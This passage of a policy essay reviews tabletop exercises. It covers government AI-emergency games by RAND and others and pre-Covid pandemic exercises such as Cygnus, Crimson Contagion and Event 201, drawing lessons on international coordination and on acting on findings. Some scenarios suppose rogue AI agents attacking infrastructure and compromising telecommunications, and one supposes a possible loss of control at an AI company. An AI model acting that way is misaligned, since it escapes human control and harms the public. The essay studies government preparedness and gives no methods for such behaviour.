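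Players will speak more freely if the notes don't name them. Under the Chatham House Rule, people may use what they hear at a meeting but may not reveal who said it or who else was there. But with only three players in each delegation, a remark about the clearing house's legal powers may be easy to trace to the person who made it, so each delegation should check the notes about itself before the others see them.

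The organisers should also keep a separate list of names and phone numbers for players who agree to share them. Without it, the rule that protects speakers could leave the organisers with no record of the only person present who knew how to reach Corvia's police.

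## What officials decided when they played AI emergencies

RAND has run hundreds of AI exercises, but most of its notes from them aren't public. Its reports on three American scenarios cover 20 runs in total. RAND also published a summary of three European sessions in July 2026, and a few other organisations have described their own games.

These accounts contain fewer decisions than one might expect. RAND's reports on its American exercises mostly record what the players argued about and what they wished they'd had. That fits RAND's purpose of finding gaps in American preparations, but it is less helpful to anyone who wants to know how governments would treat each other.

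### Three governments face FlowGPT

RAND Europe ran its sessions with the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. They held one session each for Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a government-backed AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks.

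Shamir and colleagues found that the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. This is understandable because government agencies deal with cyberattacks every day, and a model that makes attacks faster and more frequent may never produce one obvious moment when the cabinet should take over. Suppose attacks on hospitals rise from five a week to eight, then 15, then 40. Each week looks like a worse version of the last, and everybody agrees there is a crisis only at 40, three weeks after the rise began.

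Waiting for certainty is also riskier when AI is involved. In a tabletop exercise on AI-enabled cybercrime described by RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, participants noted that automated attacks could grow so quickly that officials would have to escalate while less sure of the facts.

The European officials also had no reliable way to assess FlowGPT themselves. They depended on what its developer chose to tell them, and both the developer and the government that had backed it had good reason to play down the danger. Officials thought governments could use public funding and purchasing contracts to get better information from developers. That would work on a company that wants the government's money, as FlowGPT's developer did.

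In the second turn, a competitor to FlowGPT appeared, an open-weight model that was just as capable, had few safety limits and could not be restricted in the same way. Restricting FlowGPT at that point would have inconvenienced its honest users while the criminals moved to the other model. The officials could still protect the targets, and they discussed measures such as staging mock attacks on critical systems to find weak points. But their agencies had never worked out which systems were most exposed to AI-enabled attacks, so they couldn't say where to start. They concluded that specific, practical advice to those most at risk was more useful than broad public warnings or silence.

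The officials discussed whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with a small group of trusted governments or much more widely, even with potential adversaries. Criminals can attack from badly protected computers anywhere, so everyone is safer when a rival secures its own networks. But if governments shared intelligence with that rival, it would also learn what they can detect. Shamir and colleagues do not say which view won, or whether anyone had China in mind.

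The finding that negotiation between governments was too slow rests on experienced officials' judgement of what would happen. Each session had only one cabinet, so nobody negotiated with a foreign government or timed how long it took. The officials are probably right, but their judgement can't show whether the delay would come from lawyers, mistrust or not knowing whom to call, and each cause would need a different remedy. If RAND Europe ran the scenario again, it could learn a lot by putting the three groups on a call for the second turn.

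### Rogue agents and the call to Beijing

Robot Insurgency, RAND's American scenario about rogue AI agents, has the fullest public record. Smith and colleagues ran it four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former US officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. One run had only officials, 11 in all, while another had one official among 12 players.

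In the first turn, the players didn't know whether China or a rogue AI was behind the cyberattack. They would have had to prepare to fight China in the first case but would have needed its help in the second. They also considered that terrorists might be responsible, which would require a broad international coalition, preferably including China.

Fear of another attack made this worse. The less the players knew about what might come next, the more they favoured aggressive or preventive action. A government could easily do the most damage to its relations with China in the first few days, when it knows least about whether China was involved.

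The players looked for steps that would make sense whoever was guilty. They suggested strengthening defences for critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have taken over, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These steps would give them more time but would not help them decide whether to trust Beijing.

After learning that rogue agents were responsible, players in all four runs said it would help to have a back channel to China for this kind of danger, set up well before a crisis so that both sides would already understand the problem. One run had only officials and another had just one, so the result doesn't seem to depend on who had worked in government, though it may depend on the players being American.

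The planned US–China incident channel resembles what these players asked for, but there is no evidence that the exercise influenced it. One group also noted that the rogue agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, which would make ordinary communication unreliable. A hotline that runs over the same networks might fail in the kind of emergency it was meant for. An American official stationed in Beijing, who can walk into a ministry, might then be more useful.

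The American players wanted plans for cooperating quickly with other governments, because they didn't think they could arrange much in the time the scenario allowed. The Europeans reached the same conclusion about a year later. The Americans also noticed that many of the robots they wanted to switch off might be imported, so they would need help from foreign manufacturers.

Some of their other wishes conflicted with asking China for help. They wanted ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage while the United States was in trouble, so Beijing might receive a request for cooperation just as it saw American forces moving towards Taiwan. They also wanted weapons to use against the AI itself, with ideas ranging from cutting off one infected data centre to setting off electromagnetic pulses, which disable electronics. An infected data centre could well be in China, where an American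 attack on it would look like an attack on the country.

Smith and colleagues call their report an initial view and say its list of needs isn't exhaustive. They also changed the scenario slightly between runs, which makes small differences between the groups hard to interpret. They propose letting future players identify the attacker quickly, to see how much it helps. This would be a useful test of whether players who know that China is innocent actually contact China.

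### A race with China

China is the source of the crisis in Two Moonshots, which Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) ran six times. American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party will spend $200 billion to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. AGI roughly means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person, although researchers disagree on the definition. In the second turn, a leading American company announces that it has reached what it considers AGI and asks the government for direct support.

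Nothing has gone wrong yet in this scenario, so it is not quite an AI emergency in the sense used here. But it shows how the players felt about competing with China more clearly than Robot Insurgency does.

Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to hold back its progress or speed up America's. Those who worried more about the dangers of AI were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for a working understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a real advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which the US government could carry out only by bypassing its usual procedures.

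Players agreed more about helping American companies. They often recommended investing in them and relaxing energy regulations, and they discussed giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data. The Chinese government would probably see all of this as confirmation that it was in a race.

The players who wanted an entente would have had to call Beijing at some point, while those who wanted to win had less reason to. RAND's summary does not report how many players were in each group or whether anyone proposed a call.

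The players also had trouble judging whether the claims they were given were true. Girven lists credible technical verification among the themes common to all six runs. The players couldn't tell whether 12 months was a serious Chinese plan or a slogan, and the scenario gave them only American intelligence. A Chinese participant would have given them an answer, though perhaps a self-serving one, and might have challenged the whole premise, as the senior Pakistani player did after the Naval War College's game in 1999.

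### Two games about an engineered virus

Viral Uplift is the largest of the three American sets. In it, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to get similar weapons. Shenk and colleagues report that the players disagreed about whether governments should restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them. The players were also unsure when the United States should escalate against a country that was seeking such a weapon.

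Their highest priority was better disease surveillance and earlier warning of outbreaks. They also wanted to monitor the spread of the weapons and expand intelligence and counterintelligence. These plans involve other countries mainly as places to monitor. RAND's summary doesn't mention allies or a call to Beijing, which is odd for a pandemic. An American warning system would depend on reports from foreign doctors and laboratories, and a country that suspects the United States of spying on its laboratories may report less.

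The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit in Washington, ran an exercise on a similar subject with a more international group at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 participants, including Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, Brian Tse, the head of the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI, and several former American officials. Only one participant, the director of the German armed forces' microbiology institute, is listed with a current government post.

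In the scenario, extremists posing as a biotechnology company used AI tools to engineer a virus that killed more than 60 million people in just over a year. In the last part, the players acted as an international commission of inquiry and recommended ways to prevent another attack. They judged each proposal by how well it would work, how feasible it was and how much useful science it would hold back.

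Participants liked managed access best, which requires scientists to show who they are and why they need the most powerful biological AI tools before using them. They were less sure about building automatic checks into the tools, and one participant said that current versions "aren't very good". Nobody wanted to wait and see. The group had little interest in entirely new treaties or institutions, but it thought the existing ones lacked the expertise to keep up. One of the exercise's main findings was that governments need an official international forum for discussing these risks.

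Chinese, American and European experts worked through a simulated AI catastrophe together and reached broad agreement. This was easier for them than it would be for governments in a real emergency, because the culprits in the scenario were terrorists and the players had no country to defend. They were also writing recommendations a year after the fictional outbreak, so they didn't have to make urgent decisions such as whether to close a border that night. And because NTI works to reduce biological dangers, the group it invited was unlikely to decide that the danger was exaggerated.

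Xiao publicly called for joint or parallel exercises fifteen months later. She had long experience of talks with Americans, so the idea may not have come from Munich.

### What recurs and what the scenario decides

| Exercise | Players | Runs | What they wanted from other governments | Would they have called Beijing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowGPT (published 2026) | 15 to 20 senior officials per country | 3, one per country | Arrangements that start quickly; they debated how widely to share intelligence | China isn't mentioned; sharing with potential adversaries was one option |
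| Robot Insurgency (2025) | 50 Americans, 17 of them current or former officials | 4 | Plans for rapid cooperation, prepared in advance | Yes, about a rogue AI |
| Two Moonshots (2025) | Policymakers and others, as American advisers | 6 | RAND's summary doesn't say | Some wanted an entente, others wanted to win the race |
| Viral Uplift (2026) | 119 officials, analysts and specialists | 10 | RAND's summary doesn't say | RAND's summary doesn't say |
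| Munich (2025) | 14 leaders and experts from several countries | 1 | An official international forum | Two Chinese experts were in the room |

In all four RAND exercises, players had trouble working out what they were dealing with. The Europeans couldn't agree whether they faced a crisis, and the Americans couldn't tell who had attacked them or whether a company really had AGI. Players in Viral Uplift argued about whether AI had changed the biological threat completely or only made it somewhat worse. Each time, nobody in the room could settle the question, which held up the discussion of what to do.

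Governments' dependence on private companies also comes up repeatedly. Players in Robot Insurgency wanted the government to be able to analyse an AI model quickly, then noticed that most of the people who could do it work for AI companies. The Europeans had the same problem with FlowGPT's developer. A government that gets its facts from a company also can't easily vouch for them to a foreign government.

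Players also kept wishing that somebody had made a plan, partly because RAND asks its American players which capabilities and plans they lack. But people said much the same in exercises that RAND didn't run. At a simulation in Washington on 8 April 2025, described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), players dealt with a possible loss of control at an AI company. One of them, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of it, and doubted that anybody could write one to cover every case.

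Attitudes to China depended heavily on the scenario. All four groups wanted China's help against a rogue AI, but opinion split when China was the competitor. An organiser could therefore get almost any answer about whether American officials want to cooperate with China on AI by choosing who causes the emergency. This makes it hard to interpret a result as support for cooperation, or for racing, without knowing which scenario produced it.

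The players in Two Moonshots all faced the same events but still disagreed, because they came with different beliefs about whether AI or China was the greater danger. A government can change its officials' beliefs about AI by briefing them, but it would find it harder to change their beliefs about China without some contact with Chinese officials.

### Talking about foreigners

The format may shape these results, because players who all belong to one cabinet can discuss foreign governments without ever having to deal with one. If so, such exercises should produce many wishes about other countries and hardly any offers, refusals or bargains.

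Players in Robot Insurgency asked for a back channel, and participants in the European sessions called for agreements that could start quickly. In one of the Bahrain games between Indian and Pakistani players, one side stopped answering the phone. In the other, a minister mistook a genuine ceasefire offer for a bluff. Nobody in RAND's exercises faced these problems, because the China in them was imaginary and could not refuse a call or misread an offer.

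The players in Robot Insurgency may have been too optimistic about cooperating with China, because they never heard what China would want in exchange. China might have asked to inspect the American model that the agents came from, or asked for an end to some export restrictions. Some players might then have considered cooperation less vital.

In a simulation at Georgia Tech, the player representing China quickly closed the borders and brought back pandemic-era lockdowns, causing confusion and economic instability around the world. Parv Mahajan, who directed the simulation, said he could not have predicted it. The players came from a university, so their choices aren't evidence of what Beijing would do, but they show how much changes when someone other than the scenario writer controls China.

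Besides an opponent, an exercise needs rules that leave room for diplomacy. On 21 July 2026, members of two committees of the US House of Representatives played the US side in a cyber crisis over Taiwan. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 Chinese cyber operations played China, according to *Red Kraken*, by CSIS, the Washington think tank that ran the game. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, such as ports, railways and the software that schedules cargo. An attack succeeded if the attacker put at least three more tokens on a target than the defender did.

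The members of Congress spread their tokens widely. The AI concentrated on West Coast ports, disrupting them for three to five days, and then moved on to logistics software that the members had left exposed. They may have learned something useful about defence, but the only moves were to attack and defend, so the game couldn't show whether they would have preferred to talk. The game showed that a trained agent could beat the defenders, but this doesn't establish how well it can imitate Beijing, as CSIS also claims. CSIS doesn't mention any outside check of the resemblance.

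Players may not cooperate even when they can negotiate with real opponents. In Intelligence Rising, rival teams could make deals from the first turn but mostly raced each other anyway. Giving China its own team would produce better evidence about how governments deal with each other, but the teams might well cooperate less.

All six groups in Two Moonshots used the same format, so it can't explain why players split over China. To separate the format's effect from the scenario's, an organiser could run Robot Insurgency with two similar sets of officials. One set would play a single American cabinet, as before, and the other would divide into American and Chinese teams in separate rooms with a phone between them. If the second set asked for the same back channel and used it well, the format would matter less than it seems to. If the Chinese team didn't answer the phone for an hour because it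 was searching its own networks for the rogue agents, the American team would have learned something that officials couldn't learn from the four runs with a single cabinet.

Assigning players to represent several governments is easier than recruiting people from those governments to play the roles. A simulation by FP Analytics (2024), the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, gave pairs of players roles such as the European Union, WHO, China, India, Brazil and Kenya.

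### Officials from several countries

The public record has no clear case in which serving officials from several governments played an AI emergency together, each representing their own government, and their decisions were published. Several exercises come close, but none meets all of these conditions.

Foreign officials attended CISA's 2024 exercise only as guests, and its scenario is secret. Attachés from several countries played the National Security Institute's Arctic game, but its crisis wasn't an AI emergency. The players in Munich also came from several countries, but nearly all were from outside government. On 6 May 2026, during Geneva Cyber Week, UNICC ran an exercise on an AI-driven crisis for cybersecurity and technology staff from across the UN system and other international organisations. These staff work with many governments but don't make decisions for any of them. The G7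 finance ministries have planned AI exercises but haven't held them yet.

Some governments may have done more in private, and organisers have good reason not to publish what a foreign cabinet said. A secret exercise can still give its players contacts abroad, though outsiders can't learn from it.

The best available evidence of how allied teams behave comes from an exercise at JATEC, a centre in Poland that NATO runs with Ukraine. The exercise simulated a hybrid attack on NATO members, meaning one that mixes methods such as cyberattacks, sabotage and propaganda. Some players were in Poland and others joined from their home countries, much as they would in a real crisis. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, used the exercise to draw lessons about AI-enabled attacks. The teams coordinated less well than a real crisis would require. An observer said that ministries often "work beside each other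 but not with each other". The teams also had trouble matching their responses across time zones.

The Europeans who played FlowGPT had expected cooperation between governments to be slow. The NATO teams tried to cooperate and struggled, even though their alliance has held joint exercises for decades. Governments that have never practised together, or that distrust each other, would probably do worse on their first attempt.

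## Pandemic exercises and what became of their findings

AI exercises are too new to show whether governments act on the findings, but pandemic exercises are old enough. Stern's *What The Pandemic Simulations Missed* counts dozens of them in the two decades before Covid-19, and the pandemic then showed which warnings governments had taken seriously.

### Global pandemics, mostly American players

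Atlantic Storm, held in Washington on 14 January 2005, came closest to joint play. In the scenario, terrorists had released smallpox, and North American and European leaders were meeting at a summit to respond. Current and former officials played the leaders of their own countries or organisations, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Atlantic Storm*. Research centres at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center and Johns Hopkins University organised the exercise with a transatlantic network of health and security experts.

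The players argued about smallpox vaccine. The world had about 700 million doses, enough for a tenth of its people, according to *Bioterror game finds nations reticent to share smallpox vaccine post attack*. The United States had enough for its whole population, Canada for about one person in five, and Italy and Sweden for about one in ten. Turkey and Spain asked for doses. American scientists wanted to dilute the vaccine so it would cover more people, but the Europeans objected.

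The players also disagreed about who should make these decisions. They eventually settled on WHO, though Madeleine Albright, playing the American president, agreed only reluctantly, according to CIDRAP's *Smallpox exercise shows shortages of vaccine*. Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former head of WHO, warned that its budget was about the size of a medium-sized English hospital's.

Unlike the single cabinets in RAND's AI exercises, these players had to argue about sharing with leaders whose countries were short of vaccine.

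Clade X, a pandemic exercise held in Washington on 15 May 2018, was international only in its subject. In the scenario, a new respiratory disease broke out in Frankfurt and Caracas, but no German or Venezuelan took part. The players acted as the US National Security Council, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Clade X*. Inglesby, the center's director, lists them as eight former senior US officials and a serving member of Congress, with the center's staff playing the experts. HeraldNet's *This mock pandemic killed 150 million people* gives the scenario's death toll as 150 million.

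Among other things, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2018) recommended a stronger public health system, a plan for using all the country's healthcare resources in a catastrophe, and an international strategy for dealing with research that makes pandemics more likely. Inglesby wanted the exercise to give new decision-makers in the Trump administration some experience with these problems. Three members of Congress and two senior administration officials got that experience in January 2019, when they played in a repeat of the exercise, described in CSIS's *Clade X Pandemic Simulation Exercise* (2019).

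The Johns Hopkins center hosted Event 201 with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation in a New York hotel on 18 October 2019. In the scenario, a new coronavirus passed from bats to pigs to people in Brazil. It resembled the SARS virus but spread more easily, because people with mild symptoms could pass it on. No vaccine could be available in the first year, and after 18 months 65 million people had died.

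The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Event 201* lists 15 players. Seven came from businesses, including Lufthansa, UPS and Marriott, and only three were serving officials: George Gao, head of China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC); Stephen Redd, a deputy director of the American CDC; and Lavan Thiru of Singapore's central bank. A profile of another player, reposted in Power of Women in our Sixties' *Jane Halton Leads the Coronavirus Team*, describes the group as a "pandemic emergency board". Gao was therefore not playing China, so the exercise could not show how Beijing would behave.

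The hosts made seven recommendations. They asked governments to plan how to use companies' capabilities in a pandemic, build up international stockpiles, keep travel and trade going, pay for faster vaccine development and manufacturing, and find better ways to counter false information. They also asked businesses to campaign for preparedness and international organisations to limit the economic damage.

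Of six well-known exercises held before Covid-19, only two had players from several countries:

| Exercise | Who played | International players? | International subject? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Storm (2005) | Current and former officials, as leaders of their own countries | Yes | Yes |
| Alice (2016) | English health bodies, with Welsh and Scottish observers | No | No, but players discussed South Korea |
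| Cygnus (2016) | More than 950 people from British governments and services | No | No |
| Clade X (2018) | Former US officials and a member of Congress | No | Yes |
| Crimson Contagion (2019) | US federal, state and local bodies, companies and charities | No | Partly: the virus came from China |
| Event 201 (2019) | Business leaders, experts and three serving officials | Yes, but not as their governments | Yes |

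### What the governments' own exercises found

The three national exercises in the table are better for checking what happened afterwards, because the governments that ran them could have acted on the results without asking anyone else.

The fullest account of the British pandemic exercises is *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the public inquiry into Covid-19, which can compel witnesses to give evidence. Exercise Alice, in February 2016, simulated an outbreak of MERS, a deadly disease caused by a coronavirus. The outbreak grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases, with about 650 possible contacts. The players asked how South Korea had handled its MERS outbreak the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. At the end they listed 12 actions to take, including planning for testing on a larger scale, writing a briefing paper on South Korea, and comparing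 quarantine with self-isolation.

Exercise Cygnus, that October, was much bigger. It lasted three days and was set in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that would infect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. Ministries, health services, local emergency planners and six prisons took part. The exercise report listed 22 detailed lessons and concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic.

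In the United States, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) held tabletop exercises and a seminar to prepare for Crimson Contagion, a functional exercise that ran on 13–16 August 2019, according to a presentation by the City of Chicago (2019). In the scenario, tourists carried a new influenza virus out of China, and 110 million Americans were expected to fall ill, HuffPost reported. The simulated death toll was 586,000, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia. Players were unsure which federal agency did what, HHS had trouble getting accurate information to hospitals, and the government lacked the money to respond.

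A few months later, Covid-19 exposed three failures, each with its own remedy. Officials had never rehearsed some of the problems they now faced, and had done nothing about others after rehearsing them. Some of the work they did complete was of little use against this disease.

### The pandemic nobody had played

Hallett found that no exercise in any of the four UK nations had tested an outbreak of a new disease on the scale of a pandemic. Nobody had practised mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. Exercise Alice simulated a coronavirus outbreak, but with only 50 cases. Exercise Cygnus had enough cases, but it began in week seven of the outbreak, so players had no chance to stop the virus early.

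Together, Exercises Alice and Cygnus contained most of what officials needed to imagine Covid-19. But nobody in the health department or its public health agency asked what would happen if a virus like the one in Alice spread as widely as the one in Cygnus. It was possible to imagine this, since organisers in New York came up with almost exactly that combination for Event 201.

Ministers and officials had also partly foreseen a lockdown. When they met in February 2017 to discuss Cygnus, they agreed to consider whether people outside essential services should stay at home, and asked for work on more radical ways to slow a virus. The work plan two months later included neither subject.

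The needs of vulnerable people were more clearly overlooked. Two expert witnesses reviewed the records of 12 British exercises and found no mention of them. The exercises also involved few charities or others who would have raised the subject, and only 8 of 42 local emergency planning groups took part in Cygnus.

More varied scenarios and players would help with this kind of failure. Hallett recommends letting outside experts challenge an exercise's design before anyone plays it. Organisers of an AI exercise could ask such a group to combine the last two scenarios. If one involved a faulty model in a single bank and the other an attack on every bank at once, the group might ask what happens when the same fault appears in every bank.

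### Twelve actions and nobody to do them

The health department was supposed to decide who would carry out the 12 actions from Exercise Alice, but it never did. Officials made some progress on a few of them, but they didn't write the briefing paper on South Korea or finish planning for quarantine. In September 2020 the department admitted that it would have benefited from an earlier understanding of the response in Asian countries, and that it might have started building its testing systems sooner.

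Lack of money can't explain why the paper was never written, since one official could probably have written it in a few weeks. Building laboratories would have cost a great deal, but a minister can't decide whether they are worth paying for until someone has described what they would involve.

The government set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board in March 2017 to deal with the lessons from Cygnus. The board produced a draft emergency bill and did some work on managing large numbers of deaths, but it didn't meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while officials prepared for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. The committee of ministers above it had stopped meeting after February 2017. By June 2020, work on 14 of the 22 lessons was still incomplete.

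Brexit is only part of the explanation. In August 2017, more than a year before the board stopped meeting, the official in charge of emergency planning warned that the programme lacked resources. Hallett concludes that the programme would have missed its 2018 deadline anyway. Preparing for Brexit also helped in some ways, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff and learned more about its supplies of medicines.

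The board's existence may also have done some harm. Matt Hancock, the health secretary from July 2018, told the inquiry that hearing about the board had reassured him because it suggested that everything was in hand. Four months after he took office, the board stopped meeting for a year. A minister would do better to ask which lessons the board has finished implementing since its last meeting.

Many of the lessons had already come up in a June 2003 exercise about SARS, which drew attention to contact tracing, quarantine, border checks, protective equipment, spare hospital capacity and care homes. Officials kept finding the same gaps for 13 years. Each exercise probably felt productive to participants because it gave them a list of real problems.

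American officials had less time. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* is dated October 2019, about three months before doctors found the first American case of Covid-19. According to HuffPost, the *New York Times* reported that the Trump administration did little about many of the exercise's lessons. That criticism is fair for long-standing problems, but no government could have rebuilt its hospital supply system in three months.

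The confusion between agencies would have been cheaper to fix. GAO's *Biodefense* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors, explains that federal agencies had developed a range of joint plans for biological emergencies, so the problem wasn't a lack of documents. The Democratic majority of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022) pointed out that experts had been warning about weak planning for decades.

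Event 201's hosts had even less time to influence anyone. A footnote in their recommendations cites a web page accessed on 5 December 2019, so readers had at most 26 days to act before Wuhan announced its first 27 cases. This weakens the complaint in Nautilus' *The good and bad news of a coronavirus pandemic model* that governments and businesses mostly ignored the recommendations. Atlantic Storm, held in 2005, is a better test because governments had years to act on its findings. Its players found that countries with vaccine were reluctant to share it, and in 2021 rich countries still vaccinated most of their own people first.

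#### Would a deadline have helped?

Hallett wants the British governments to publish a report within three months of every civil emergency exercise, and within six months an action plan that sets out who will do what. They could withhold material for national security reasons. She also wants a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. The UK Government (2025) was still issuing progress updates on these recommendations in June 2025, 11 months after her report.

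Under these rules, the government would have had to publish the Cygnus report by January 2017 and the action plan by April. Anyone would then have had almost three years before Covid-19 to ask about the missing work. Instead, local councils' national association got the Cygnus report only after another organisation went to court in 2020, and it didn't learn that Alice had taken place until 2022. Its chief executive said that knowing about the discussion of quarantine would have changed how councils planned.

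The same deadlines would have made little difference after Crimson Contagion. HHS would have published its report in mid-November 2019 and its action plan in February 2020, when the virus was already spreading and there was little time left to act on the findings.

Publication could also make reports blander, or tempt officials to design exercises that nobody can fail. But secrecy does not guarantee candour, since Hallett found plenty of jargon and euphemism in documents that officials never expected the public to see. A government could publish the list of actions and who is responsible for each, while keeping the discussion private. For a joint exercise, governments may not all agree to publish more than this.

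Hallett has no doubt that Britain would have been far better prepared if it had finished the work. South Korea's experience supports her. It had expanded its laboratories and isolation beds after MERS, and it was quick to find and isolate people with Covid-19. But South Korea had learned from a real outbreak, which its officials and voters were unlikely to forget. Even if Britain had written all 12 papers from Exercise Alice, it might not have paid for the laboratories.

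### Eight beds

In March 2015, English health officials ran an exercise on Ebola. The hospitals involved were confident they could treat one patient but saw serious problems treating several. Shortly afterwards, the health service set up a programme for dangerous infectious diseases and opened four new centres for airborne ones.

The exercise worked as intended, in that officials found a gap and paid to close it. The programme was designed with SARS and MERS in mind, so it addressed the right kind of disease. Hallett calls it a notable success for small outbreaks. But each centre routinely had only two beds, or eight across England.

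Britain's only pandemic strategy, from 2011, was for influenza, and the government virtually abandoned it when Covid-19 arrived. The strategy assumed that officials couldn't stop the virus and would mostly be coping with its effects. Work on mortuaries and emergency laws could be useful in any pandemic, but it did nothing to slow the spread of Covid-19.

Officials reasonably prepared for influenza, which had caused several pandemics, but they were wrong to assume they knew which type of virus would come next. Before paying for a measure, they could ask whether it would still help if the disease were ten times as common, or spread before people felt ill. A testing system that can expand would still help under those conditions, but eight isolation beds would not.

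AI planners could ask similar questions. After an exercise, a government may get one company to promise that it can shut down its model within an hour. That promise would be worth having, but it would not help against an open-weight model, as the officials who faced FlowGPT's competitor discovered.

A recommendation can also be wrong. Event 201's hosts urged countries to keep travel and trade going during a severe pandemic and warned against unjustified border measures, though they allowed for extra disease control on routes that stayed open. But Hallett reports that Taiwan limited the spread of Covid-19 partly by restricting international travel early. Recommendations reflect their writers' judgement, and a scenario with an audience and news bulletins can make that judgement look more like a finding than it is.

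### Did anyone call a fellow player?

The players in Event 201 included Gao, the head of China's CDC, and a deputy director of the American CDC. Eleven weeks later, on 3 January 2020, Gao told the American CDC about an outbreak of pneumonia in Wuhan, but he spoke to its director, Robert Redfield, who had not been a player.

The two agencies had worked together for years, and their heads would presumably have spoken without any exercise. Wuhan's health commission had also already announced the outbreak three days earlier, on 31 December. US officials therefore had a senior contact in Beijing whom they could reach by phone, but they needed him to know more or be free to say more.

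There is no known evidence that any player used, during the pandemic, a contact made at Event 201. Some may have done so without it becoming public, since officials don't usually disclose how they met the people they call. Only three of the 15 players were serving officials, so there were few government contacts to make.

It is unclear whether anyone from Atlantic Storm used a contact from it in 2020. Most of its players had probably changed jobs by then, but some younger people around the exercise had become more important. Anders Tegnell, who attended as an observer from Sweden's health and welfare board, led his country's response to Covid-19 as state epidemiologist. He also belonged to the expert network that helped to organise the exercise and had been meeting since early 2002. If he did call someone he knew from the network in 2020, its three years of meetings before the exercise would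 deserve at least as much credit as the one-day exercise itself.

The clearest link between exercise participants and a real response comes from a domestic exercise, Crimson Contagion. Dozens of people from Connecticut's health department took part, and many of them were leading the state's work on Covid-19 less than a year later, according to Government Technology. They had at least recently worked through a simulated pandemic together. It is hard to say whether this improved their response without comparing Connecticut with a similar state that hadn't taken part.

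Connecticut did one thing that the organisers of Event 201 and Atlantic Storm mostly didn't: it sent the staff who would do the work.

### When an exercise looks like a plot

By January 2020, people were asking whether Event 201 had predicted the outbreak in China, and some claimed that the organisers had planned the outbreak. The exercise lent itself to these claims because it simulated a new coronavirus and was held with the Gates Foundation a few weeks before one appeared. One of the hosts' recommendations probably added to the suspicion, because it asked media companies to make sure that false messages were suppressed.

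The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020), issued on 24 January, replied that the center had modelled a fictional pandemic and had explicitly said it wasn't a prediction. Eric Toner, who directed the exercise, later told Nautilus that its model was fairly crude and meant only to start a discussion.

In March 2021, NTI and the Munich Security Conference held an online exercise for 19 leaders and experts from Africa, the Americas, Asia and Europe. In the scenario, an engineered strain of monkeypox spread from the fictional country of Brinia and killed 270 million people in 18 months. Full Fact's *Monkeypox simulation event doesn’t mean outbreak was planned* explains that the fictional outbreak began on 15 May 2022. That same month, doctors began finding real cases in countries where monkeypox was unusual.

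The American broadcaster Glenn Beck discussed the exercise on 23 May in a show that got more than 120,000 views on YouTube. He had done a segment on Event 201 in 2020, according to Tech Policy Press' *The next pandemic*. The story about the later exercise was easier to spread because an audience had already learned what to look for from the one about Event 201.

NTI called the timing "purely a coincidence" in a long set of published questions and answers, and explained that its advisers had suggested several possible diseases. Organisers had chosen monkeypox partly because it differed from the Covid-19 virus and would make players consider different problems. The disease was also a known danger, and Nigeria had been dealing with an outbreak since 2017.

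Coincidences like this are bound to happen, because organisers hold many exercises and choose threats that experts consider plausible. If 50 groups each rehearse a different plausible disaster, one of them may well seem to have predicted a real event within a few years, and people will share posts about that exercise rather than the other 49.

Like pandemic exercises, AI exercises will be blamed for the events they rehearse. This could happen sooner with AI, because several organisers have based their scenarios on AI-driven cyberattacks, which already happen. If the G7 rehearses an attack on banks and a real one follows a month later, some people will conclude that finance ministers arranged it. After a joint exercise, a hostile government could also spread the story, or a participating government could find it convenient to blame its partners.

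#### What openness can do

The hosts of Event 201 streamed it live, named the players, and put the videos and recommendations online. This openness didn't prevent the rumours, and it gave people plenty of clips to take out of context. But it also let Full Fact check the claims against a public record in *Event 201 didn’t predict the Covid-19 pandemic*. If the exercise had been secret, the only reply would have been an assurance from the organisers.

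Secrecy doesn't prevent leaks either. The draft report on Crimson Contagion, marked for official use only, reached the *New York Times* in the middle of the pandemic. HHS released its *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) that September, four months after a formal request, and by then it looked as if the government had been hiding it.

Organisers can easily take a few precautions. They can write "Day 1" instead of a date in the near future. They can also publish a short note beforehand on why they chose the subject, which is much more convincing than an explanation written after a similar event has happened. The Johns Hopkins center now states at the top of its exercise pages that the scenario and the model's inputs were fictional. Governments that take part in an exercise together should also agree on who will answer questions if something similar happens,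 because slightly different denials from several foreign ministries would keep the story in the news for weeks.

These steps may help a journalist or a worried official who has an hour to find out whether the exercise was real and what it was for, though they won't persuade a committed believer. Cygnus still provides the stronger reason for openness, which is that councils and care homes can't act on warnings they haven't seen.

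### Governments that play as themselves

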